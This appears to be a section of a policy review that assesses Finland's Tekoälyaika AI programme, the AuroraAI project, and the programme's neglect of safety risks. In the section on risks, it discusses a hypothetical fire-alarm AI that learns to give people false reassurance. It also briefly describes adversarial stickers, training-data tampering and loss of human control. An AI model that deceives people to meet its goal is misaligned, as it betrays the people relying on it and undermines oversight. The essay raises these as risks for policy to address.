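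The ethics challenge was voluntary, but binding laws came later. Amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since May 2023, allow authorities to automate decisions only by applying rules written in advance by people, and only where nothing is left to the system's discretion. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on the providers and users of high-risk systems, with obligations taking effect in stages. A Finnish act on supervision followed in January 2026. It divides enforcement among existing authorities, with the transport and communications agency Traficom as the central contact point.

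### AuroraAI as a test case

AuroraAI shows what happened when officials tried to build the human-centred AI that Tekoälyaika's steering group had recommended. Civil servants at the Ministry of Finance conceived and ran it as a separate programme. The steering group bears some responsibility for the idea, which it promoted as the way to put ethical principles into practice in the public sector, but none for AuroraAI's management.

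AuroraAI was meant to use personal data to suggest public and private services to people at turning points in their lives, such as a student's first move away from home. Its promoters described a "digital twin", a data model of a citizen that the citizen could consult about the future.

Work on ethics began early. During the preparatory project, Haataja, who had chaired Tekoälyaika's ethics sub-group, helped to draft a preliminary ethical code (Haataja and Latvanen, 2019, *Etiikka-työkokonaisuuden suositukset*). The legal side was less developed. In a statement on the plan, the office of the Chancellor of Justice (Oikeuskanslerinvirasto, 2019) thought the goal was well described but found it unclear how the programme would secure users' legal protection or meet the constitution's requirements of good administration, partly because the ministry had not yet chosen its solutions.

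Many of the problems Tupasela saw while on the ethics board were political questions that the developers had treated as technical ones. For example, if the network was open to every private provider, a government service might recommend crystal healing to a cancer patient, but shutting providers out could distort competition. One presentation proposed using games and rewards to "hook" people on self-improvement. The developers dropped the rewards when they realised that the state would then be defining a good life. Privacy also conflicted with usefulness, because the law strictly limited how much personal data the system could combine, while recommendations based on anonymous groups were too general to help anyone.

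AuroraAI's results are disputed. The ministry's closing report, *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti* (Ruostetsaari, 2023), puts the budget at EUR 11.2 million and spending by the end of 2022 at EUR 9.7 million. About 85% of the budget went to technology, including a recommendation engine and chatbot software. The report also summarises an independent evaluation by the consultancies Owal Group and 4Front. They concluded that the programme had delivered the required outputs and broadly met its goals, though the goals were so general that success was hard to judge. Three-quarters of respondents to their survey considered the programme innovative, and 59% thought its managers had led it clearly and with determination.

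Others considered AuroraAI a failure. VTT, RISE and TNO report that members of the programme's own ethics group told the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* that it was both a potential "big brother" and a technical flop. The three organisations themselves judged it overambitious and poorly planned. Tupasela writes that it never produced an AI system that anyone could test. Santeri Räisänen, a technology researcher at the University of Helsinki, wrote in FCAI's *What we learned from AuroraAI* (2023) that the network did work in practice, but only as an add-on to Zekki, a wellbeing questionnaire for young people. The AI recommended outreach youth work no matter how they answered the ten questions.

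These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The programme had mostly delivered the components listed in its founding decision, which is what the evaluators checked, but it could not do what its promoters had described to the public, which was the critics' concern. Later events support the critics. Ruostetsaari wrote in a report dated February 2023 that a state agency would maintain and develop the network as part of its normal work. By October the agency had changed its plans, and users learned that the network would go offline at the end of the year.

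Niko Ruostetsaari defended the programme at a panel discussion that November. He said it had been an experiment and had taught the ministry much about the legal limits on using data. He dismissed the ethicists' fears as "dystopian fantasy", based on early plans rather than on the technology the programme eventually built. He had a point, since a system that always recommends youth work has little power to dominate anyone. But an ethics board has to examine plans, because the important choices are made before a system is running. According to FCAI, Tupasela concluded that officials should first ask whether a problem needs AI.

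AuroraAI is therefore weaker evidence about voluntary ethics than its critics sometimes suggest. It failed mostly because its aims were unclear and its promises excessive, and a stricter ethical code would not have fixed either problem. It does support Raskulla's worry about treating citizens as customers, since its designers imagined people choosing among public and private services, guided by the state's software. It also shows how little an advisory group could settle, because the firmest limits on AuroraAI's use of personal data came from legislation that its developers had to obey.

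## Did it overlook long-term and safety risks?

Tekoälyaika treated the dangers of AI mostly as a matter of computer security. The last key action in the final report from Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, number 11, covers misuse, hacking and error. The report does not discuss people losing control of advanced AI, AI helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, or research into keeping very capable systems safe. The assessments discussed so far concentrate on money, authority, business and ethics, so this criticism rests on a reading of the programme's own documents rather than on published criticism.

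### Misuse, attacks and mistakes

The steering group divided AI's security risks into malicious use of AI, malicious influence on AI systems, and "fallible AI". Malicious use means that someone programs a system to affect people or other systems for their own purposes. The group's example was influencing how people vote.

In an attack on an AI system, an outsider exploits a weakness in the software. The group mentioned that attackers had deceived programs that recognise traffic signs. A few stickers on a sign may be enough to make such a program misread it. Attackers can also tamper with the data a system learns from.

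AI can fail even when nobody attacks it. The steering group explained that biased or harmful data can distort how a system classifies things and makes decisions. It gave no specific case, but a diagnostic tool trained mostly on men, for example, may miss an illness in women.

Key action 11 also mentions larger dangers, including autonomous weapons and disinformation in the rivalry between China and the United States, misused drones causing an air crash, and unrest if AI led to unemployment. The group warned that power cuts or failures in connected digital systems, deliberate or accidental, could "in the worst-case scenario" stop "the whole society". This is the closest the report comes to describing a catastrophe. The group proposed making infrastructure more reliable and securing supplies in an emergency. These measures would help after many kinds of failure but would not prevent an AI system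 from causing one.

The list of risks omits a system that works well, is not under attack, and reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted. A member of the public raised a similar problem in 2017, in one of 46 responses to an online consultation, quoted in the ministry's 2017 report. The respondent asked whether a fire-alarm system may lie to people on the lower floors, telling them not to worry, to prevent a crush while the upper floors evacuate. In that example, a programmer would have chosen the lie. A system that learns from experience might learn that false reassurance gives the best results, and its owners might notice only later. "Fallible AI" could be stretched to cover this case, but the steering group discussed fallibility in terms of bad data, and better data does not correct a badly chosen goal.

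### Remedies from cybersecurity

Most of the remedies came from existing cybersecurity policy. The steering group pointed to an update of the national cybersecurity strategy and to Kyber 2020, a scheme that helped companies and public bodies resist and recover from cyberattacks. It recommended better foresight "as part of cybersecurity", attention to AI in measures under the new strategy, and support for Finland's digital-security companies and their skills. The emphasis on cybersecurity is partly due to the source material, since the passage on the three risks draws on work about AI and cybersecurity by two writers at DIMECC, an industrial innovation company.

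Business interests mattered too. In 2017 the steering group described growing threats as "a significant new market" and saw an opportunity for Finland to supply AI to the defence sector. In 2019 the measures under key action 11 included a roadmap for growth in digital security and a Business Finland programme to help companies in that field innovate and expand abroad. The group argued that such growth directly improves the security of society. That is plausible for protection against hackers, which customers will pay for, but less plausible for dangers that fall mainly on people who are not the customers.

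The steering group also went beyond ordinary cybersecurity by asking for tools to evaluate and audit how AI systems operate, and for research to make AI techniques more reliable. Both would be useful for advanced systems, because judging whether a system is safe requires some way to test it. But the group only encouraged organisations in the field to start such projects. It set no budget or deadline and made no particular body responsible. None of the eleven measures it proposed for the following twelve months came from key action 11.

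### Human-level AI as a tax problem

The final report discusses AI that can do most of what people do, in a chapter based on interviews with nine international experts. They included Doina Precup of the AI company DeepMind, Masashi Sugiyama of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and Harri Valpola, founder of the Finnish company Curious AI. According to the chapter, AI may match or exceed human performance in most tasks in 20 to 50 years. Most people would then no longer need to work to produce goods and services, so paid work would become less common, the tax base would erode, and society would need other sources of income and revenue.

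The chapter draws no conclusions about safety. Machines that outperform people at most tasks would presumably also be better at managing companies, writing software and defending computer networks. Whether people could still correct or stop them is therefore at least as pressing as who would pay tax. The panel's five recommendations to Finland concern talent, sales to other businesses, democratic principles, user acceptance and the free movement of data.

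However, the interviewers asked where AI was going and what opportunities this created for Finland, so the experts may have had worries that they did not mention. The chapter also merges most of the answers, so a reader cannot tell how many of the nine experts shared the 20-to-50-year estimate or what they based it on. The chapter is better evidence of what the programme wanted to know than of what the experts thought about risk.

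Elsewhere the chapter raises the question of control, without connecting it to human-level AI. It says that whether an AI system should act independently depends partly on the risks of the task. It then plays down the need to understand how the systems work. Deep neural networks, the technology behind most recent progress in AI, are "black boxes" whose inner workings are hard to interpret. The chapter compares them with the 4G telephone network, which people use without understanding it, and concludes that the issue is trust rather than transparency. The comparison is weak because the engineers who built the 4G network understand it and can trace a fault, while the developers of a large neural network often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

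### Was it reasonable to leave these risks out?

The programme's assignment, set out in Lintilä's decision of May 2017, was to produce a plan to make AI and robotics a cornerstone of Finnish companies' success. A group with that task could reasonably leave the safety of hypothetical systems to others, but it was also asked to propose a wider mandate for itself, covering the long-term promotion of AI and the broader social changes that digitalisation would bring. Ala-Pietilä and Lundström wrote in 2017 that the work called for measures "reaching far into the future".

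A better defence is that the AI of the time was narrow. An appendix to the 2017 report explains that AI could beat people in some fields, such as translation, but that the same system could not drive a car. General AI, a human-like system able to do many different tasks, was "a long way off", and the steering group advised readers to be critical of "the more fantastical future visions and threat scenarios". This was a fair description of the AI that Finnish companies were using. The examples in the final report include software that predicts faults in lifts, recommends recipes and detects epileptic seizures at night. All of these can fail, sometimes with serious results, but none could plausibly escape human control.

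Other countries had similar priorities to Finland's. The steering group cited a review by CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, of the EU's strategy and 17 national strategies at the end of 2018. According to the group, the strategies focused most on industry, competitiveness, research and access to experts. Many covered ethics and data policy, and fewer dealt with the future of work or with AI in government. By that standard, Tekoälyaika was broader than many of its counterparts.

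Still, at least one government had put long-term safety on its agenda before Tekoälyaika began. In October 2016 the United States published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, whose research priorities included long-term AI safety and "value alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. The comparison with Finland is imperfect, because the US plan was for research rather than for applying AI, and the United States had far more money to spend.

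A small country also has little control over how the technology develops. The steering group expected most advances to happen outside Finland. It argued that a small country could not restrict AI alone without enormous economic cost, and that rules should come from broad international agreements. This is a good reason not to draw up national controls on advanced AI, but also a reason to raise the subject abroad, where Finland was unusually well placed. Ala-Pietilä chaired the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Finland was about to hold the presidency of the Council of the EU. The steering group recommended the digital economy as a key theme for the presidency.

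These arguments excuse the programme for not setting up measures against loss of control, which would have been premature for a body that advised companies on adopting AI. But they do not explain why the final report discusses how human-level AI would affect tax revenue but not whether people could control it. The steering group could have asked a ministry or the Finnish Center for AI to track progress towards general AI and report on the risks, at very little cost.

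### How the forecasts have fared

The experts' estimate, counted from 2019, puts human-level performance in most tasks between 2039 and 2069. Progress by late 2026 suggests that AI may reach that level before 2039 in work done on a computer. The research organisation METR measures the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

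These are largely software tasks, and the measure allows the model to fail half the time. The measure does not cover physical tasks such as nursing, cooking or repairing a lift, so the forecast for "most tasks" is still unresolved. But advanced AI can be dangerous without physical abilities, because a system that writes software better than its supervisors may be hard to supervise.

The experts were less accurate about how progress would happen. They divided AI into three waves, following John Launchbury of DARPA, the American defence research agency. In the first wave, programmers wrote knowledge and rules into the machine by hand. In the second, which was dominant in 2019, machines learned statistical patterns from data. The experts expected existing machine-learning methods to reach their limits and a third wave, in the 2020s, to combine learning from unlabelled data with older symbolic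 methods such as logic and search.

The experts were right about unlabelled data. Developers first train today's language models to predict the next piece of text in huge collections of writing, which people don't have to label. Large neural networks trained on ever more data have also continued to improve, although the experts expected this approach to reach its limits.

The prediction about symbolic methods is harder to score. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step by strict logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities,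 who develop and use the language, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A neural network and a symbolic system therefore both contributed to the proof, much as the experts had imagined, but the symbolic system was a separate tool for checking the work.

The idea of a third wave also supported the programme's industrial plans. The chapter suggested that Finland's long tradition of research on learning from unlabelled data could give it a head start, and the steering group hoped that AI that needed little data would become a Finnish export. Some of the people involved had a stake in this view. Valpola's company worked on such methods, and Samuel Kaski, one of the three interviewers, directed the Finnish Center for AI, which the steering group named as an example of Finland's strength in the field. Small-data methods may still suit factories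 and hospitals, but the most capable systems have come from companies with vast amounts of data and computing power, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Finland is therefore more exposed to safety decisions made elsewhere than the steering group expected.

### What later policy has taken up

AI 4.0 did not fill the gap when it was launched. *Artificial Intelligence 4.0* (2021), the programme's first interim report, published by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, lists four tasks for the steering group: to describe the state of advanced digitalisation, set a target, propose actions and plan how to carry them out. None concerns the risks of advanced AI. The report's summary of Tekoälyaika's "key actions" also omits security, because it takes them from the list of measures for the following twelve months.

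More recent Finnish initiatives also focus on using AI. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists a Finnish roadmap for data centres and a shared vision for AI in health and social care up to 2035. About 300 members of a professional network helped prepare the vision in May 2025. They foresaw AI coordinating preventive care and making independent decisions, and recommended action on legislation, skills, data and collaboration. They gave AI a much larger role than Tekoälyaika's steering group had given it in its vision for 2025, in which AI would mostly support people rather than decide for them.

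In Finland, the binding rules for the most advanced models come from the EU. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include loss of control, and the European Commission enforces those duties itself.
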